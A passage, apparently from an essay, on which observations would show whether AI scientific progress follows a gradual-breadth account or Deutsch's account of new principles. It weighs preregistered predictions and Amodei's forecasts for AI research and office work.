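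The most important observation would be an AI producing a new principle, but which view this supported would depend on how the AI became able to produce it. If general-purpose models gradually became able to choose good questions as they improved at everything else, that would favour the breadth view's account of progress. If that ability appeared suddenly in a system with a new design and then led to discoveries in several fields, it would favour Deutsch's account.

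Either way, the principle would need a fair test. The physicist at Science 2.0 asks the developers to publish a numerical prediction, with its uncertainty, before the data exist, and then have independent experiments check it. He would also want to know how many theories the developers had tried, because if they had tried many, some would match known results by luck.

Amodei's dates allow an earlier test of which change comes first. He expects AI to do Nobel-level research in several fields by January 2028, and half of white-collar jobs to disappear three years later. If office work changes on that scale first, while laboratories still need people to run experiments, Erdil and Barnett will have been closer to the truth.
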